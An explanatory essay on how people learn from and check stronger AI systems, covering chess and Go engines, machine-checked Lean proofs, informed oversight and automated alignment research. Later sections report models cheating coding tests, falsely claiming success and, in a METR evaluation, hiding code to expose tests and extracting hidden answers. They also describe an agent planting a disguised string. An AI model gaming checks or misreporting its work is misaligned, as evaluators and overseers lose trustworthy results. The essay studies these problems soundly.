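The teachability filter used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers collected positions in which its vector distinguished AlphaZero's plan from a worse one. They picked a student that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it to match the finished program on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Students trained on such positions improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

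The novelty filter compared how closely each remaining vector could be reconstructed from patterns of network activity in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer reconstruction no matter how many patterns were used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 in every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters. These concepts are "novel" only in this sense, and a grandmaster might still know them.

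Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose moves without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or explanations of the concepts. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

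| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report stronger statistical evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But that standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern would have a standard error of at least 0.3.

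A larger problem is that no control group of grandmasters took the final test after studying ordinary AlphaZero games, or after no teaching at all. The improvement could come partly from easier puzzles, or from learning that the answers tend to be counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players of this calibre already look for unobvious moves. Their experiment with the weaker AlphaZero also tested random positions for comparison, so the evidence that these particular concepts can be taught is stronger for the program than for people. The human study, which they call a proof of concept, shows that four exceptional players matched AlphaZero more often after seeing its continuations, but not why, or whether weaker players would do the same.

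### Professional Go before and after strong engines

Go offers far more data. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong engines became publicly available the next year. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken only from the first 60 moves of each game.

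They measured quality by comparing each move with KataGo's choice in the same position. If KataGo's move had a win rate of 55% and the professional's had 52%, the professional's move scored 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17.

Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their data. These novel moves began to come earlier, and their quality rose by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. Novelty can't directly account for much of the improvement, despite the paper's title, since each game has only one such move. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before the engines, and were still about 0.1 worse afterwards. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

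Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, looked more closely at the period around the 2017 release of Leela, the first strong engine open to the public. They analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, or 30 moves per game. Before the release, the average move had a win rate 2.47 percentage points below that of the engine's best move. Afterwards, the gap was 0.756 points smaller on average, and at most 1.3 points smaller. The players also made fewer large errors. Younger players improved more than older ones, and less skilled professionals more than the best.

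Professionals may not use engines during matches, so Choi and colleagues attribute the change to what players had learned. But another change in training at about the same time could have contributed. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps to address this. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This comparison provides the kind of control the grandmaster study lacks, although army service may have affected the players' training in other ways too.

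Both large studies use an engine to judge whether people have learned from engines. If the engines share a blind spot, a player who copies it will appear to improve. Game results alone could not show that professionals as a whole had improved, because when they play each other, every win is also a loss for the group. But Choi and colleagues found that better moves by the engine's measure eventually led to more wins, which suggests the measure reflects real strength.

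### Beyond memorised openings

Players could have raised their scores just by memorising engine openings. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every earlier sequence in the data, but quality also improved between moves 21 and 50.
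- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. These replies improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from engine games to the data, as if engines had played them just before 2016. Human games still became novel earlier, so players were not simply repeating those engine games.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole games, but they are weaker evidence against memorising smaller patterns. Go openings often develop separately in the four corners, so a board position can be new even if the player has studied each corner before. A player can also prepare for an opponent's common departures, and a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be another move that an engine recommended. Players could therefore have learned a large stock of local patterns and some skill in choosing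 between them.

The newest data concern style rather than quality. Cerioli and colleagues measured "strategic tension" in professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Strategic tension is roughly how much the fate of one part of the board depends on others. They drew a network linking groups of stones and contested areas, then added a stone at random and used KataGo to see how the predicted control of linked parts changed. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which is high when many parts of the board strongly affect one another.

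Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, professionals have come closer to Leela Zero's level. General improvement probably doesn't explain the rise, because tension falls as players progress from beginner to expert.

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI. The timing of the peak supports this, but the rise began years before any program could beat a top professional. They also found that human error rates in balanced positions rise steadily through the late middlegame, while those of tournament engines seem to stay low. Players may have adopted the engines' complicated positions without learning to handle them as well. Cerioli and colleagues warn that learners who passively copy AI output may leave the critical reasoning to it.

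### Copying, predicting and explaining

Copying an engine's move requires only remembering it and repeating it in the same position, which can be worthwhile in openings that come up often. There is good evidence that engines have influenced players' choices in this way. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match an engine's, and suggests that people copy and retain the engine's solutions. But it is impossible to tell from matching moves alone whether a player remembered the answer or worked it out.

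Predicting the engine's move in a new position requires something more general, though it may only be a feel for which moves look right. The grandmasters' final test measured this ability directly, but it used few puzzles and had no control group. The Go studies provide stronger evidence that players choose better moves in unfamiliar positions, although the doubt about local patterns remains. But these studies measure the quality of players' moves, and a player can find a good move without being able to predict the engine's.

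A player who can explain a move knows what makes it good and when it would stop being good. In one of Schut and colleagues' puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour seems pointless until AlphaZero later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced to h6. A player who knew only that AlphaZero had sacrificed its queen might try the same idea in a position where it loses.

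This grandmaster went from zero to two correct answers out of four on the concept behind the puzzle. Grandmasters could also give sensible reasons for some of AlphaZero's moves after seeing its continuations, such as that a queen move protected a pawn and stopped an enemy knight. But Schut and colleagues did not score these explanations, and they admit it is unclear exactly what positions sharing a concept have in common. The Go studies contain no explanations at all. The evidence therefore suggests that players can copy an engine's moves and, less firmly, that they choose better moves in new positions, but it does not show that they can generally say why the engine's moves are good.

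Researchers could test a player's explanation of a move by changing a detail the player says is essential, such as the position of the pawn on h6, and asking the player whether the move still works. If the engine checked the answer, the player would still be relying on its evaluation, but remembering the original move would no longer be enough to answer correctly.

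## Machine-written proofs that are checked but not understood

A simple program can check every step of a machine-written proof that a mathematician cannot follow. The mathematician may therefore be better off than a chess player who cannot see why an engine rates a position highly and may have to trust its score. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

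### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes one reason mathematicians wanted such programs. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

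OpenAI used Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013, originally to check software. Lean treats a statement as a *type* and a proof as a *term*, a piece of program code that has that type. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that, for any two propositions p and q, "q and p" follows from the assumption h that both are true. The second line is the proof term. The right half of h proves q, the left half proves p, and `And.intro` combines these into a proof of "q and p".

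Lean's *kernel*, a small part of the program, works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement. Here both are "q and p", so the kernel accepts the term. If the two halves of the term were in the other order, it would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it. The check does not depend on what p and q are about.

The term for a research-level theorem can be enormous, but each step is mechanical in this way, and the kernel can check them all without an overview of the argument. The time this takes depends on the proof's length and the calculations in it, not on how hard the proof was to find. A weak checker can therefore certify a proof that no person can follow. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, which has to question the prover and accept a small chance of error, the kernel reads the entire proof, so chance plays no part. However, this requires that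 somebody be able to write the proof out in full.

An extreme example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he found it with the company's model Claude and published no readable proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean. At one line per second, a person would need about 590 eight-hour days to read them. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

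The user still has to trust the kernel, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that outsiders ran one of OpenAI's earlier proofs through checkers they had built, and it passed. The user should also check that the code contains no extra axioms and no `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean accept a gap in the proof.

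### No interpreter to search for

Unlike the person in the cold room, the user here shares a language with the server, so it doesn't need to try out interpreters. It doesn't understand the proof, but it can run the kernel on the first message it receives and get a reliable verdict, even if the server is careless or dishonest.

Trial and error still happens, mostly on the server's side, where a model can write a proof, run the checker and try again. The feedback is richer than pass/fail because Lean reports where a proof fails and what was required there. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Strogatz (2022), in *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, that Lean flags anything imprecise.

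### The October 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI published the manuscripts on 6 October with a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They cover 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

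Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number at 300, which is 42% of 722.

Even this overstates how many main theorems Lean has checked. Buzzard puts the number of theorems with Lean code at 290 in a November blog post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). In around 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 250, or roughly a third of the total if each manuscript has one main theorem.

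OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and concedes that results without a formal proof may contain errors. It promises to correct errors quickly and keep the earlier versions public. The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

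Anyone can download the code for a complete Lean proof and repeat the check. Manuscripts without one need human readers, and progress has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory, and found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs Lean has not checked. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

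At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. Thezvi argues that the model must be good at verifying its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. This is some evidence, but mathematicians have to be able to read a paper to find its mistakes, so errors in the unreadable ones could go unnoticed for a long time. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician calls the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

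### What the kernel does not check

Lean's kernel checks that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem. A statement can also be easy to prove because it applies to nothing, as with any claim about all even primes greater than 2.

The kernel is therefore safe as sensing for the goal of proving a formal statement. Most readers, however, want to know whether a conjecture in ordinary mathematical language is true, and the kernel is not safe for that goal. If someone has mistranslated the conjecture into Lean, the kernel will still accept a proof of the wrong statement.

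People can check the translation without reading the proof, which saves a great deal of work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release from August 2026, ran to 249 pages. It contained ten results, each with a formal proof that a machine can re-check (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Someone checking the translation only has to compare the written and formal statements of the results and check every definition the formal statements use. The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a line or two of Lean, but those lines state it correctly only if the definition of the zeta function behind them is right.

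One of the October manuscripts shows how a verified theorem can differ from the one readers expect. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, without any restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. Buzzard found that the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not its main result. He calls this an impressive achievement in itself, and adds that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the main result. But a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code that compiled could easily have thought it did.

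A Lean proof may also fail to match the written proof published with it. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, by showing that their solutions can break down. It published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two and concluded that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

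An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean may change the argument wherever this helps to get the code accepted. The result is still a proof of the theorem, provided the formal statement is correct. But a mathematician who reads the original manuscript to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no program has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can make such translations reliable. They claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (determining whether any given program will eventually stop), which no computer can solve in general. Their result applies to methods that must work for every text, so experts can still agree on what one short statement means, but it is a reason to doubt any company that promises to automate translation completely.

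Even experts may disagree about whether the statement that was proved is the right one. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the standard description of three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The company had a written proof on 9 September but postponed the announcement until it had finished the Lean version, according to its statement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). A committee of five outside physicists then checked that the formal statement, within about a million lines of code, matched the problem, and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

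Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI did not prove what the official prize problem asks for. The problem's description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence". A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but establishes too little about that limit. Woit says that OpenAI proved only weak existence. The passage he quotes from the description is hard to dismiss, but Jaffe and Witten seem more favourable to the result than he is. Jaffe sat on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Running the kernel again would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which theorem the problem requires.

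The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth proving. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Readers interviewed by The Verge found that some of the results repeated earlier work.

### Whether a proof nobody understands is of use

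Those who welcome the results mostly praise the theorems and say little about the proofs. One of the October manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis but far stronger than anything proved before. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

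Their enthusiasm does not depend on anyone understanding the proofs, because mathematicians can use a theorem by citing its statement. Thezvi mentions that the result about the zeta function gives a much better estimate of the number of primes below a given number. It also gives a fast way to compute square roots modulo a prime without random choices. Mathematicians have proved many other theorems by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof is correct, they can drop that assumption without reading any of its 17 million lines.

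James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Both believe the proof is correct. In his October lecture at Caltech, Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that blindly getting better at it alone is "now actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term. Maynard and 24 other Fields Medal winners had already signed an open letter about misaligned goals between AI companies and mathematicians. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* summarises the letter's warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose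 of mathematics.

How much is lost when nobody understands a proof depends on why people wanted the theorem. A result about the zeta function has consequences that follow from the statement alone. Engineers, however, already use the Navier–Stokes equations every day and will keep using them whether or not the solutions can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem, hoped that deeper insight into the equations would give researchers new tools for complicated solutions, and eventually better models of turbulence. Confirming that the theorem is true does not provide those tools.

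People may still come to understand these proofs. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on major AI-produced results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the advisory group called the October release the start of a process because people still need time to fit the work into existing knowledge.

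AI systems may also do some of the explaining. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to derive readable accounts from it. People may learn a great deal from such an account, but it is a translation from Lean into English, and the kernel cannot confirm that the two versions contain the same argument, as with the Navier–Stokes manuscript.

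## Work whose quality the weaker party cannot check

Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands, because everything that makes the proof correct is in the proof itself. The quality of most other work depends partly on things that the work doesn't show, so someone overseeing an AI system may have to judge a picture, a plan or a research paper by how it looks.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), called this the **informed oversight problem**. Suppose an overseer wants original art and rewards an AI agent for every picture they like. A close copy of a painting the overseer has never seen gets the same reward as an original. If the agent looks at other paintings while it works, the overseer can check which ones. But if it memorised them during training, that knowledge is somewhere in its parameters, and Christiano thought recovering it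 would take new techniques.

The overseer here is the user, and the agent is the server. They share a language, and the overseer may even be more capable than the agent. jessicat's *Informed oversight* (2016), an online encyclopedia entry, explains why this may not be enough. The overseer's rating gives the agent the right incentive only if it estimates the work's value as well as the agent could. But while producing the work, the agent may have thought of things that never occurred to the overseer.

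### A planted string

In one of jessicat's examples, an agent must fill in part of a sudoku grid with entries that belong to some complete solution. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few entries. If the puzzle has many solutions, the overseer may find several without learning whether the agent's entries belong to any solution. The overseer can fix this by simply asking for the full grid.

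Another example has no such remedy. Let O be a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The overseer wants a string that is *not* the output of O for any short input beginning with 111. The agent is supposed to toss coins, since a random string will almost certainly qualify. Instead, it could pick a short x, compute O(111x) and submit the result. If O is a standard function such as SHA-256, this string will pass any practical test of randomness. The tests are correct, because the string has about the right number of 1s and no visible pattern. To expose the agent, the overseer would have to try every possible x, which takes about 10^18 attempts if x has 60 bits. If the overseer used the string as a secret key, anyone who knew x could reproduce it.

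A comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* explains how the two examples differ. In the sudoku case, the agent can prove that its work is good, and the overseer can reward it for doing so. In the other case, an agent whose work is bad could prove it by revealing x, but an honest agent has no short proof that its string is good. The overseer therefore needs a way to get the agent to produce evidence against its own work.

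Christiano considered giving the agent a reward equal to the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. For example, an agent that admits to copying a painting may lose more in rating than it gains in bonus. According to the comment on Arbital, the agent could also choose work simply because there is a lot to explain about it.

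Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* makes another proposal, which assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints, at least one of which would expose any concealment. For the copied picture, the hints could be all earlier paintings. If the overseer picks one at random and only one in a million reveals the copying, the penalty has to be at least a million times what the agent gains by copying. The agent also has to understand this arrangement correctly, since it will almost never experience the penalty. It is much less clear what the hints would be for a subtle mistake in a research paper than for a copied painting.

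### Errors that reviewers miss

Many AI companies plan to have AI agents do much of their alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

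The problem lies in "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, it is easy to tell whether the code for an experiment runs, but much harder to tell whether an experiment on a small, safe model reveals anything about a large, dangerous one.

If agents learn from human approval, training will tend to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, of which 80 are obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The table shows two possible effects of training:

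| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| Training removes 90% of obvious and 10% of subtle errors | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |
| Training removes half of the obvious errors and disguises the others | 0 | 60 | 6 | 54 |

In the middle row, the remaining errors are mostly subtle, but reviewers miss fewer of them than before. The concentration of errors where reviewers are weakest therefore makes the review misleading but doesn't by itself make the research worse. Reviewers who still think they catch about three-quarters of all errors would conclude from the nine they found that about three remain, when 17 do. In the bottom row, the research looks better than before but contains twice as many undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to fear this kind of outcome, but they do not measure how far training removes errors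 and how far it disguises them.

They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily fix this but might not think to look for it. Similar leaks could occur through channels that people cannot read, as in subliminal learning, where a model picked up another model's preference from lists of numbers.

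Even research without errors can mislead if people combine it wrongly. Suppose researchers initially think a model is as likely to be scheming as not, then read ten papers that each double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about one in a thousand. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may amount to a single piece of evidence, in which case the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability is one in three. Agents that share parameters and training data are likely to share assumptions.

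Human scientists also make undetected errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects such errors, but they argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because the experiment that reveals the error could be the release of a dangerous system.

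This last step is the strongest part of their argument. The claim that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's is less certain. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, so the claim is mainly a prediction about future agents. They suggest testing it by having non-experts review work on tasks that only experts can judge.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

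In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth argues more broadly against handing over intellectual work that one could not do oneself. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. No one can draw them, but the client doesn't know enough to see this. The client's sensing is therefore not safe, and they could easily hire a charlatan and be happy with the result. Wentworth concludes that trial and error will not help, because a client who does not notice a failure has nothing to correct.

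Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this "proves way too much". He noted that Tim Cook could not have designed an iPhone and the head of Boeing could not have designed a modern plane, yet both products work. Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds because the client could have done each piece of the work, or because the product is standardised and other experts notice when someone gets it wrong. Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, paid for a custom app to keep track of customers and got one that was slow and full of bugs. Simon Fischer pointed out that it takes no programming skill to notice that an app is slow. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle still couldn't tell which programmers were competent. So his uncle had safe sensing but couldn't afford a long search for a good programmer.

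A commenter called DirectedEvolution listed products that were hard to build and easy to evaluate. Anyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back, and an ordinary trial could show that the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked. For products like these, a client with no expertise can offer a prize to whoever succeeds. This works only if a non-expert can verify the result, the reward attracts capable people, and the task is possible. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody then had a standard way to tell whether a treatment worked.

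The examples show that checking is often easier than producing, but they are all products that users can see working. A phone's owner can easily see that it makes calls, but no number of successful calls would show that it never sends the owner's messages to a stranger. The central claim of alignment, that a system will not do certain things in situations nobody has tried, is similarly hard to check. DirectedEvolution accepts that there is currently no reliable way to verify this claim, so the two sides disagree less about alignment than about outsourcing in general.

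A review published below Wentworth's essay defends the principle that understanding a good idea is easier than inventing one. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone who had not. This is a good reason to think that experts can learn from solutions they could not have found. But it helps only if true arguments are more persuasive than false ones, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they are once agents have learned to please reviewers. The reviewer also thinks outsourcing could work only for cautious developers who proceed one step at a time and have safeguards against deception that do not yet exist.

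Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, because the better they understand it, the more AI work they can check.

### Training on work that people can grade

*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) suggests that people may not need to grade the difficult work. Developers would train agents on easier research questions and reward them for how they reason, for example whether they respond properly to evidence and identify the important uncertainties. To keep graders from rewarding agreement, they would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. Clymer prefers "how will student loan policies affect university enrollment?" to "should guns be legalized?" Several agents trained in slightly different ways would then debate the questions that people cannot judge, such as whether to release a new model.

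Developers could test the method by withholding everything written after 2020 from the agents and checking whether they can forecast later events or rediscover later results. Success would be impressive evidence of ability but weaker evidence of honesty. Because the developers already know the answers, an agent optimizing only for their approval would also do best by answering correctly.

Clymer recognises that an agent that seeks the truth and one that seeks approval may behave identically on every question people can grade, and differ only on those they can't. Clymer therefore makes the proposal conditional on other research that can rule out approval-seeking agents. Without that research, the proposal doesn't answer Wentworth's objection.

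One critic in the comments adds that the agents must not be able to tell original research from research that people know how to evaluate. Keeping them ignorant of the difference could mean withholding so much knowledge that they are of little use. Another says the real danger is work with flaws so subtle that finding them takes longer than doing the work oneself. Clymer replies that agents trained to look for such flaws will find them, as long as people can recognise the flaws during training.

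The other main approach is *scalable oversight*, which breaks a task into parts that are easier to judge. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a person might need to settle only the point that everything else depends on. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but they also think that some of the parts will still require difficult judgement and that existing methods provide no way to combine uncertain answers that share the same assumptions.

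### Scores that depend on catching cheats

In programming, a model can cheat or falsely claim success when the check is weaker than the goal. Developers sometimes give a model an impossible coding task, on which any claim of success must be false. According to company reports that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on such tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

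In June 2026, cheating made METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to interpret (METR, 2026). The evaluation was meant to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

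| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Still, an evaluator who could see only whether the tests passed would have arrived at the last figure, about 24 times the 11.3 hours METR gets by its usual rule. Any cheating that METR missed makes 11.3 hours too high, but it could be too low if the model would have solved some of the tasks honestly had it not cheated.

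These results show that models exploit weak checks, but they don't show that models learned to do so in training. METR says the prompts and the exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Still, pass/fail training would reinforce any cheating the checker missed.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An overseer can usually correct a bad result after discovering it, but some bad results rule out a second attempt. The theory of goal-oriented communication excludes these cases by assuming that goals are forgiving, meaning that early mistakes don't prevent later success, and that servers can still help after any history. If one wrong lever locked the door and flooded the room, searching through the 24 matchings would no longer be a sensible plan.

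Most theories of learning assume that mistakes can be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that standard algorithms essentially try every possible behaviour, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to Heaven, where reward is high for ever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low for ever. An agent with no prior knowledge can learn which is which only by choosing one. Some theories avoid the problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from its current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs optimally, because no action available there would earn it more reward.

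In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks what a mentor would do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of these payoffs. This is a much stricter standard than a low average risk, because an agent with a 1% risk per round has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

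To avoid asking every time, the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that, for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

In other words, what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what it would do in this one.

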